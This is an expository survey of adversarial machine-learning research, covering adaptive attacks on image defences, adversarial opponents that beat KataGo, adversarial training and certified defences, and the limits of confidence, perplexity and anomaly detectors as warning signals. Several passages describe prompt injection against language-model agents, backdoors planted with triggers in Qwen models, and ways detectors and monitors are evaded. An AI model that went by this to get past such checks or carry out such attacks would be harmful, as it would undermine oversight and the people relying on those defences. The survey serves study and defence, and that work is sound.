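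Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified. The attacker may use every detail of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. They compare this to the final test of an ordinary model, because if the defender changes the defence afterwards, the old result no longer counts and a new attack is needed.

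A random test set gives an estimate of accuracy with a margin of error in both directions, but an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. When an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may have missed a weakness, and no formula gives the probability of each.

### Image defences in 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's inventors had reported that it was robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none offered a proof. Seven shared a weakness, and the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

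They called the weakness obfuscated gradients. Most attacks on images follow the gradient of the model's error. The seven defences made this gradient hard to calculate, for example by rounding pixel values, adding randomness or passing the image through a very long computation. Images that the model misclassified still existed close to the originals, but the usual attacks no longer found them.

| Defence | Accuracy under the inventors' attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
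|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of pixel values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| "Cleaning" each image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

In the first defence, the coarse coding reduced robustness, since adversarial training without it kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The defended model had trained on a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

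Some of these failures were predictable from the inventors' own figures. An attacker who can see a model's parameters should do at least as well as one who can't. Yet attacks built on a different model cut the accuracy of the coarse-coding defence to 67%, while direct attacks left it at 80%, so the direct attacks were clearly not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change to the input.

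Almost no new defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got around them all. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. The attacks required no new techniques. Many researchers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it.

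The thirteen defences weren't quite a random sample of published defences, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to cover a range of ideas and skipped any that seemed likely to fail in the same way as one already chosen. If the sample had been random, we could be 95% confident that at least 79% of all such defences would fail. Tramèr and colleagues did report every defence they selected, so the result still supports a fairly confident prediction that new image defences without proofs will generally turn out weaker than their inventors report.

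The pattern has continued with language models. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automatic attacker that reruns its search against whichever defence is in place. This casts doubt on the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. The attacker targets language-model agents by hiding instructions in the text they read. Defences that tried to recognise malicious text were at a disadvantage, because the attacker can always revise its text after the defence is set. The two strongest defences, CaMeL and ROPE, instead restrict where the details of an agent's actions may come from. Rewording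 an attack doesn't lift such a restriction, which is probably why they held up better. The researchers ran the evaluation only once, so the exact figures come without an estimated margin of error.

### A superhuman Go program and its weak opponents

Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable system still needs special defences. The best programs play far better than any person, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

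Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a new network only to beat it. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they couldn't read its parameters.

Wang and colleagues trained their first opponent with 0.13% as much computation as was used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead, by getting it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. They then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

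So they trained a second opponent against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually rated its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. The trick also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
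|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Looking further ahead clearly helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. (With only 50 games, the true rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.)

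The opponent that beat KataGo is a very poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single rating of strength can rank them all. KataGo's record against ordinary players was accurate, but it gave almost no indication of how KataGo would do against a player trained to exploit it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

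The result is unusually well confirmed. KataGo's developer, David Wu, reproduced both weaknesses. An expert player on the research team learned the ring strategy from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the strategy against KataGo and four more programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The trained opponent did much worse against programs it had never played, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People seem to have understood the idea behind the strategy and adapted it, which the network couldn't do.

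### New defences and newly trained opponents

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the ring opponent won none of 50 games against a KataGo that examined just 32 positions per move. After further training against the new version, the ring opponent won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

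In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two more defences for KataGo. In one, they alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the design behind most language models. The table includes the earlier defences, with the number of positions examined per move in brackets where known.

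| Defence | Win rate of the old attack | Win rate of a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Practice with rings, to May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| More practice with rings, to May 2024 | 0% | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% (65,536) |
| Transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The middle column shows the scores on stored attacks. A developer who relied on them would have judged all these defences successful.

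The defences made attacks harder. Later opponents needed more training for each point of win rate, and some failed when the program looked further ahead. One opponent trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But the final opponent still took only 26% as much computation to train as the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, but that the attacker still has the advantage.

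Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. They changed its size or the stones inside it, which matters little to a human player. After 2022, people could therefore have predicted the kind of failure fairly well, but not the arrangement of stones that would cause the next one. The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, but they didn't test this.

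### Where adversarial training holds

Two of the nine defences from 2018 survived, and both were forms of adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, replaces the usual average loss with the loss after the worst change δ that the budget ε allows. Training looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest value of

E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses the strongest attack found in a reasonable time. This does not prove that the network is robust, but the method's measured accuracy under attack has fallen only slightly, from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 to 44% on RobustBench. Other defences lost tens of percentage points as soon as someone attacked them seriously.

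This record applies only to the kind and size of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against changes whose size is measured differently. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested larger budgets. They counted how many rounds of refinement an attacker needed to make models that answer questions about pictures give a chosen wrong answer. A model with light adversarial training at a budget of 2/255 withstood 19 rounds on average at 16/255, against 6 for an untreated model. At 64/255 both failed after 6 or 7 rounds. A model with much heavier training at 8/255 withstood all 100 rounds at 16/255 and about 25 at 64/255. Protection therefore extends somewhat past the trained budget and then fades. The averages cover only twelve cases, so they are rough.

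Language models show a similar pattern. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained against an attacker that was also learning. After training, the success rates of two established attack methods that write readable prompts fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. The success rate of a third method, outside the main focus of the training, fell from 62% to 25%. All three methods adjust their prompts to the model under attack, but nobody designed them for this defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

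*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that, after a decade of work, adversarial training still holds up in tests but takes a lot of compute for large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that defences tend to address specific attacks, while an attacker needs only one undefended route.

### A proof for each input

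Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, replaces the contest with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every number in each copy, asks an ordinary classifier to label them all and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is more than one half, no change of Euclidean length less than

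R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. For noise of 0.5 (on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1) and a probability of 0.99, the calculation has three steps:

1. The noisy copies form a bell-shaped cloud around the image, and 99% of the cloud lies in the region that the classifier labels "cat".
2. The worst case for the defender is a region with a flat boundary that the attacker approaches head-on. For the region to hold 99% of the cloud, this boundary must be Φ⁻¹(0.99), or 2.33, standard deviations from the centre.
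3. "Cat" loses its majority only when the attacker has moved the centre as far as the boundary, a distance of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works or how clever the attacker is. It needs a value for p, which the defender has to estimate by sampling. The i.i.d. assumption is safe here because the defender generates the noise and the attacker can't influence it. If about 690 noisy copies all get the label "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. The result is an instance prediction that no attack experiment can provide, although it predicts where failure will not happen.

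The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. It also covers only small changes to the input. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, it covers an even change of about 5/255 in every number, which is less than the 8/255 that attackers are usually allowed. It would cover changing one of the numbers from 0 to 1, but not two of them. Rotating a picture slightly or putting a sticker on a road sign changes the numbers by far more than that.

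The radius is also hard to extend. Doubling it at the same noise level would require p to be about 0.999998, and establishing this would take more than 4 million copies, all classified the same way. The alternative is to add more noise, but noise of 0.5 already makes a photograph hard to recognise.

The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* mentions that attackers have broken certified defences too. These attacks don't refute the theorem, because they use changes longer than the certified radius. The changes still look harmless to a person, which shows that Euclidean length is a poor measure of what people notice.

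### More computation at answering time

Adversarial training and smoothing require the defender to specify in advance what the attacker may change. Nobody can list every way to reword a request to a language model, so Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a defence that needs no such list. They let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason at length before answering, use more computation on each answer.

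Longer reasoning worked well as a defence on tasks with a clear right answer. In one set of tests, the model had to do arithmetic and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. For a fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the model answered questions from web pages containing planted instructions.

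Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much computation it was using. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five computation settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between all took about 16, so resistance didn't rise steadily with computation. Doubling an attacker's work is worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop anyone willing to make about 23 attempts.

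Zaremba and colleagues found several cases where extra reasoning stopped helping. When the rules were ambiguous, attackers found wordings that the rules didn't clearly forbid, and more reasoning made little difference. Some inputs led a model to reason less than usual, which removed the protection. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often on answers with the very longest reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop. The average benefit therefore doesn't predict what will happen on a particular input.

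Altered images were the clearest exception. McDonald and colleagues report that attacks on a version of o1 that could process images succeeded 46% of the time, and the maximum amount of reasoning reduced this only to 39%, although the images hadn't been designed for that model. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, so it mainly helps models that are already fairly robust.

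McDonald and colleagues tested this by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt, a crude way to make a model use more computation. At the attack budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the number of rounds an attacker needed from 25 to 63 for the heavily trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the untreated one. In a second test, on 200 stored attack images, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained model and from 38% to 44.5% for the untreated one. They report that only the first gain is statistically significant. But the two gains differ by only nine images, so this test is weak evidence that the heavily trained model benefits more. The tests with repeated instructions support their idea better. Size alone did not make up for a lack of robustness, since a model with 90 billion parameters gained only half a percentage point from reasoning on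 attacked images.

### Is the cost of defence predictable?

A developer may be able to predict how much computation a model needs to resist a known attack, even if nobody can predict the next one. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated this amount from data that Howe and colleagues had published on adversarial training of language models used as classifiers, mainly for spam detection. The eight models, from the Pythia family, ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale fixed the method of analysis in advance and measured how much computation each model needed to keep a standard attack's success rate at or below 10%.

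The answer fitted a power law. The computation needed grew as

N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 4 times as much computation for its defence, or between 2.6 and 6 times. The computation used for pretraining these models grew in proportion to N, so defence took a shrinking share of it, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer training examples, although each example cost more.

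To check the law, Canale fitted it without the largest model, then forecast that model's cost. The measured cost fell within the forecast's 95% interval. Forecasts for much larger models are less precise. For a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested, the uncertainty in the exponent alone means that the cost could be anywhere from 7 to 36 times higher. Weak evidence also suggests that the cost rises more steeply among larger models (p = 0.06). If so, the law's forecasts would be too low.

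The exponent depends on the method of defence. When models trained against a weaker attack that made random changes, no model of any size reduced the stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target. That attack still succeeded at least 15% to 35% of the time, so there was no exponent to estimate. On three other tasks, where models trained against the stronger attack, the exponents were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49.

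Canale acknowledges several limits to the result. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, which may have exaggerated the burden on small models and made the exponent too low. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same training schedule, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to rule out much. Canale studied simple classifiers and makes no claim about today's leading models. The same kind of attack was also used in both training and testing, so the law forecasts the burden of resisting an attack method the defender already has, and an adaptive attacker would look for another.

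In a pilot experiment, a backdoor was easier to remove when the defender knew its trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that a trigger made them produce a hostile phrase. Canale then trained the models on examples of good behaviour. When half of the examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When none contained it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

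Because Canale changed only whether the clean examples contained the trigger, this experiment gives more direct evidence than the earlier ones that clean training removes a backdoor mainly when the training happens to address it. If the defender knows the trigger, removing the backdoor takes little effort, and the amount is fairly predictable. Too few runs succeeded without that knowledge to estimate any trend with size. The experiment used a single trigger and stored the backdoor in a separate component that later training could counteract but not alter, so backdoors in ordinary models may be easier to remove.

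## What a model's confidence shows when inputs are deceptive

A model's confidence does not show who produced an input or why, and neither does how unusual the input seems. Many proposed safeguards use these signals to detect when a model is being fooled, so that a person can take over the case. If this detection worked, even a model that attackers can fool would be fairly safe to use.

### Data as testimony

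People judge testimony partly by how the speaker came to give it. A stranger's remark that a restaurant is good counts for more than the owner's, even if the words are the same. Much of the data models use is also testimony, because somebody chose what to write or send.

Suppose that 90% of the claims an insurer receives are honest. A repair receipt comes with 90% of honest claims but only 9% of fraudulent ones, because convincing receipts are hard to forge. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim with a receipt is honest:

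odds after = odds before × P(receipt | honest) / P(receipt | fraudulent)

The prior odds are 9 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.09, or 10, so the posterior odds are 90 to 1. Then a program that forges receipts for free becomes available.

| Share of fraudulent claims with a receipt | Ratio | Probability that a claim with a receipt is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10 | 98.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 90% |
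| 100% | 0.9 | 89% |

In the second row, having a receipt is not evidence for or against fraud. In the third row, it is slight evidence of fraud, because some honest customers lose their receipts and no fraudster does.

A model trained on the old claims would still assign a 98.9% probability that a claim with a receipt is genuine. Of 1,000 new claims, 910 would come with a receipt, and 100 of those would be fraudulent. The model would therefore be wrong about 11% of the claims with receipts, ten times the 1.1% its confidence implies. The receipts look the same as before, so a claim contains no sign of the change.

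*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) identifies a mistake in how ordinary classifiers treat inputs that someone may have altered. A classifier that receives x′ uses P(y | X = x′), the probability of label y if x′ is the original input. It should use P(y | X′ = x′), the probability of y if x′ is what arrived, possibly after someone altered it. Training data are enough to estimate the first probability, but estimating the second also requires a forecast of how people alter inputs.

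Data can mislead even when every record is true. Suppose a treatment worked for 50 of 100 patients, and someone deletes 20 of the failures and enters 20 of the successes twice. The file now shows 70 successes in 100. An analyst who began with no opinion would estimate a success rate of about 70%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and would consider the true rate of 50% practically impossible. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) develops attacks that choose which true records to delete or repeat to push an analyst's conclusions towards a target. These attacks changed the conclusions substantially with relatively little effort. They could also corrupt one conclusion while barely changing the others, which would make them harder to notice.

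### Calibration is an average

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c

When a model is well calibrated, its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration is an average over a distribution of inputs, so good calibration on one distribution doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. The insurer's model, for example, was perfectly calibrated before the forgeries began, but not afterwards.

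A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast is the same on wet days and dry days. Similarly, a model might give 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and get 100 wrong, including every answer to one kind of input. An attacker who sends only that kind of input would get a wrong answer every time, still at 90% confidence.

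### Moving the prediction or the uncertainty

Bayesian models seem better at indicating when data doesn't support a prediction well. Such a model keeps a probability distribution over possible sets of parameters and combines their predictions. Its uncertainty includes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Epistemic uncertainty should grow as inputs get further from the training examples, so it might serve as a warning.

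In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked both the prediction and the stated uncertainty. To change the prediction, they altered the inputs of three regression models to push the output towards a target of twice the average value. With the same small limit on alterations, the typical gap between prediction and target shrank by 84% for house prices, 31% for wine quality and 17% for the heating needs of buildings. In another test, a winery slightly misreported its laboratory measurements to a rating agency, which raised the estimated probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90%.

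One experiment attacked the uncertainty estimates of a small network trained on handwritten digits. Before the attack, the network was mostly confident about digits and uncertain about images of letters, which it had never seen, so a user could have screened out the letters. Small changes to the digits made the network uncertain about them. Making it confident about letters was harder, but the attack still nearly erased the difference in uncertainty between letters and digits. The letters were probably harder because uncertainty rises in most directions away from the training data, while confidence requires moving an image into a region that the data cover.

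Attackers could use false confidence to get a bad input accepted, or false uncertainty to send so many good inputs to human reviewers that the reviewers may stop paying attention. The network tested had only 20 hidden neurons, and the attackers knew its parameters, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere. But Arce and colleagues point out that changing an input in their regression example can't affect the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, so an attacker can change only the epistemic part, which could have warned of an unfamiliar input.

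### Perplexity outside the training distribution

Researchers often assess language models by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on strings of at most 16 bits to judge whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and tested each copy on strings of lengths seen in training and on strings of 128 bits.

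On strings of familiar length, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy almost perfectly (the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On the long strings, the correlation was positive, meaning that higher perplexity tended to go with higher accuracy, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

Overconfidence can produce this reversal. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always has the same confidence c, its log-perplexity is

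−a · ln(c) − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a log loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence has a log loss of 0.70, which is worse, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Perplexity can also stay low when a model makes a mistake, because it averages over every token in a text. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a transformer of the usual kind can confidently copy one string however long it gets, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on perplexity. Suppose the model should copy 999 zeros followed by a 1, but it writes 1,000 zeros. If it gives each correct zero a probability of 99.9% and the final 1 a probability of 0.1%, its perplexity is 1.008, where 1 is perfect. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with some noise. This averaging could help a deceiver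 who needs only one wrong digit in a long document.

Calculating perplexity in these tests required the correct answers, which a user doesn't have for a new input. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using perplexity to choose between models than against every attempt to detect a model's errors from its confidence.

### Better classifiers and unfamiliar images

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested whether better image classifiers are also better at spotting unfamiliar inputs. They compared 56 classifiers with the same design (ResNet-50) and training set (ImageNet) but different training methods. They tested 21 detection methods on each classifier with eight sets of unfamiliar images. The score was the chance that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

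Among classifiers up to 76% accurate, the standard model's accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to detect unfamiliar images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above 76%, the correlation was −0.08, which is closer to no relation than to the decline Krumpl and colleagues describe. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to detection among the more accurate models, which are the ones a buyer would consider.

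Detecting unfamiliar images also turned out to be a separate problem from detecting the model's mistakes. The simplest method, which treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity, scored 91% at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model had classified correctly, but only 68% when the model had misclassified the familiar ones. GRAM, which uses statistics of the network's internal activity, scored 90% in both cases. But at telling the model's correct answers from its mistakes, GRAM scored 50%, no better than guessing. A detector could therefore be excellent at spotting unfamiliar images and still give no warning of errors on images that seem familiar.

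### What a novelty detector has to assume

A novelty detector learns only from familiar examples but has to reject things it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that in several settings no learning method can do this reliably. Suppose every bolt in a training sample is between 9.9 and 10.1 mm wide, and a new one measures 10.12 mm. It may be an unusually wide bolt from the same factory or a bolt from a different one, and the sample doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

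Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but the number of possible images of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so the guarantee has little practical value.

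Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained a more hopeful result by also assuming that every unfamiliar input is more than a fixed distance τ from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training sample grows. With τ = 0.05 mm and a training bolt of 10.1 mm, it would accept the new bolt.

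The assumption that inputs a model gets wrong will look unlike its training data is reasonable when a digit classifier receives a photograph of a shoe. It fails in an evasion attack, because the attacker starts with an input that resembles the training data and changes it only slightly.

### Detecting attacks

Researchers have also built detectors for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such detectors and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to attacked images. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence was in use.

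Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general reason for pessimism. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels an original image, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε of it. Anyone could use this detector to classify an image that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, use its label.
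2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts. The original is in that range, so the search can't fail.
3. Use the label of the accepted image. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the label is correct.

The search turns a good detector for changes of size ε into an equally good classifier for changes half that size. It needs no extra training data, but it would take far too long in practice.

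Tramèr used this result to check the published claims for 14 detectors. In 12 cases, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector of attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against changes of length 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that length, 1.45, where the best real classifier reached 30%. Most of the detectors had not been tested against an adaptive attacker.

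The argument doesn't prove that these detectors fail, since unlimited computation might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts this, because the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. Certified defences, whose figures are proven, fit the theory well. One classifier achieved 39% at a perturbation of 4/255, and one detector achieved 37% at 8/255. Allowing a model to reject inputs therefore seems to about double the perturbation budget it can handle.

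### Real patterns that people miss

Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features suggest that attacked images may lack a sign of tampering because they contain real evidence for the wrong answer. Some philosophers take this to mean that a classifier that calls a dog a cat after an invisible change never understood what a cat is, while others think it has found useful patterns that people can't see.

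In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Cameron Buckner also considers whether the patterns are artefacts of how networks process data. A lens flare is a similar artefact. It isn't an object in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses produce it can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, we need to know how a pattern arises before we can decide whether to rely on it.

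Freiesleben and Grote, in *Beyond Generalization* (2023), define robustness as the stability of one thing, such as a model's accuracy, under specified changes to another, such as the pixels of an image. They distinguish it from both generalisation and uncertainty. By this definition, a cat classifier that fails under tiny pixel changes lacks one kind of robustness, but the failure alone doesn't show whether it has learned something real about cats.

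Even a real pattern stops being good evidence once it is cheap to forge, as with the insurer's receipts.

### Putting a price on false signals

Strategic classification includes the money or effort needed for faking in the learning problem. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant changes their features if a better result is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The Jury tries to choose a classifier that gives the right answers after these changes.

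Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true credit score is at least 600. A loan is worth $500 to an applicant, and artificially raising a score costs $10 per point, so nobody will pay for more than 50 points. If the lender sets the threshold at 600, everyone with a true score of 550 or more can get a loan. If the lender sets it at 650, loans go to exactly the applicants whose true scores are at least 600.

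The drawback of this solution is that applicants with true scores between 600 and 650 now have to buy points to get loans they deserve. It also works only if points are expensive enough. If a point costs only $5, applicants can buy 100 of them, and the threshold of 650 again admits everyone from 550 upwards. If points are free, like the forged receipts, no threshold works.

The best rule is also a threshold in the special case of "separable" costs that Hardt and colleagues studied, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls that assumption "strong and somewhat unrealistic". For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best result is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is hard to find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. So a lender who knew every cost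 exactly might still be unable to work out the best rule.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a learner who knows neither people's true features nor how hard it is for people to misrepresent them, and who must learn from their responses over many rounds. It measures the learner's regret, as in online learning, but takes into account that people would have responded differently to another classifier.

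### Forecasting an opponent with unknown aims

Game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and knows that the other knows its own. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes an alternative without this assumption, in which the defender assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) contrasts this approach with ordinary risk analysis, which also doesn't need common knowledge but can't represent an opponent who thinks strategically.

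*Adversarial classification* (2018) applies the method to classifiers. The defender imagines many possible attackers, works out the best attack for each, and uses the resulting mixture as a forecast. The insurer, for example, might think there is a 70% chance that forging is free, so that every fraudster encloses a receipt, and a 30% chance that the old rate of 9% still holds. The forecast share of fraudulent claims with a receipt is then

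0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.727

The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule falls from 10 to 0.9/0.727, or 1.24, so a receipt now raises the probability of honesty from 90% to 91.8%, instead of 98.9%.

One objection is that this replaces one unverified assumption with another. The insurer used to assume that new claims would resemble old ones and now assumes a 70% chance of free forgeries, which may be little more than a guess. The analysis could also regress endlessly because, as *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) acknowledges, a defender may have to consider how the attacker analyses the defender's own decision, which raises the same problem at a further level.

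Incentives and costs are arguably easier to check than distributions. The insurer can't sample next year's claims, but it can find out what a forged receipt costs by trying to get one. Rough limits may also be enough. The lender only needs to be confident that a point costs at least $10 and that a loan is worth no more than $500.

This reply is fairly convincing when cheating takes money or physical effort. It is weaker for altered images, where a change takes almost no money or effort once the attacker has the software. The price of an attack can also fall suddenly, and some attackers want to cause damage rather than make money. But stating the assumption about costs at least gives defenders something to monitor.

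### Trusting the source

Another option is to judge data by where they came from instead of what they look like. *WAPP* (2026) tests this idea using web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website. The system learns from live traffic what each form field normally contains, then blocks everything else. Attackers can try to corrupt its rules by adding their own requests to that traffic.

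Without any filtering, two malicious requests among about 1,000 training requests for a username field (0.2%) made the finished rule admit 17% of the test attacks on average. Five (0.5%) made it admit half, and 1% made it admit all of them.

The researchers then tested seven filters on simulated traffic. They scored each one by how well it blocked attacks and kept the learned rules free of contamination.

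| Filter | Score when used alone |
|---|---|
| No filter | 53% |
| Limit on requests from one network address | 53% |
| At least 50 different addresses | 57% |
| Requests spread over at least 12 hours | 57% |
| At least 50 requests | 57% |
| No alarm from the existing firewall | 73% |
| Successful response from the website | 73% |
| Special characters allowed only if at least 90% of entries contain them | 74% |
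| All seven together | 90% |

The content rule helped most and was the only filter whose removal lowered the combined score. Source and timing helped little. This is evidence against only a weak form of provenance, because one attacker can control many network addresses. In a further test, the attacker used 60 addresses over more than 12 hours, which met the source and timing requirements. The content rule still worked because the attacker's special character never appeared in more than half of the entries. To defeat that rule, an attacker has to outnumber the honest users, which is much harder than collecting addresses. A verified customer account would be a stronger form of provenance, but none of the seven filters used one.

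The content rule also rejected 28 of the 43 legitimate usernames in a sample. Lowering the requirement from 90% of entries to 10% let all 43 through and still stopped the 13 genuine attacks in the test, but it presumably makes the rule easier to poison.

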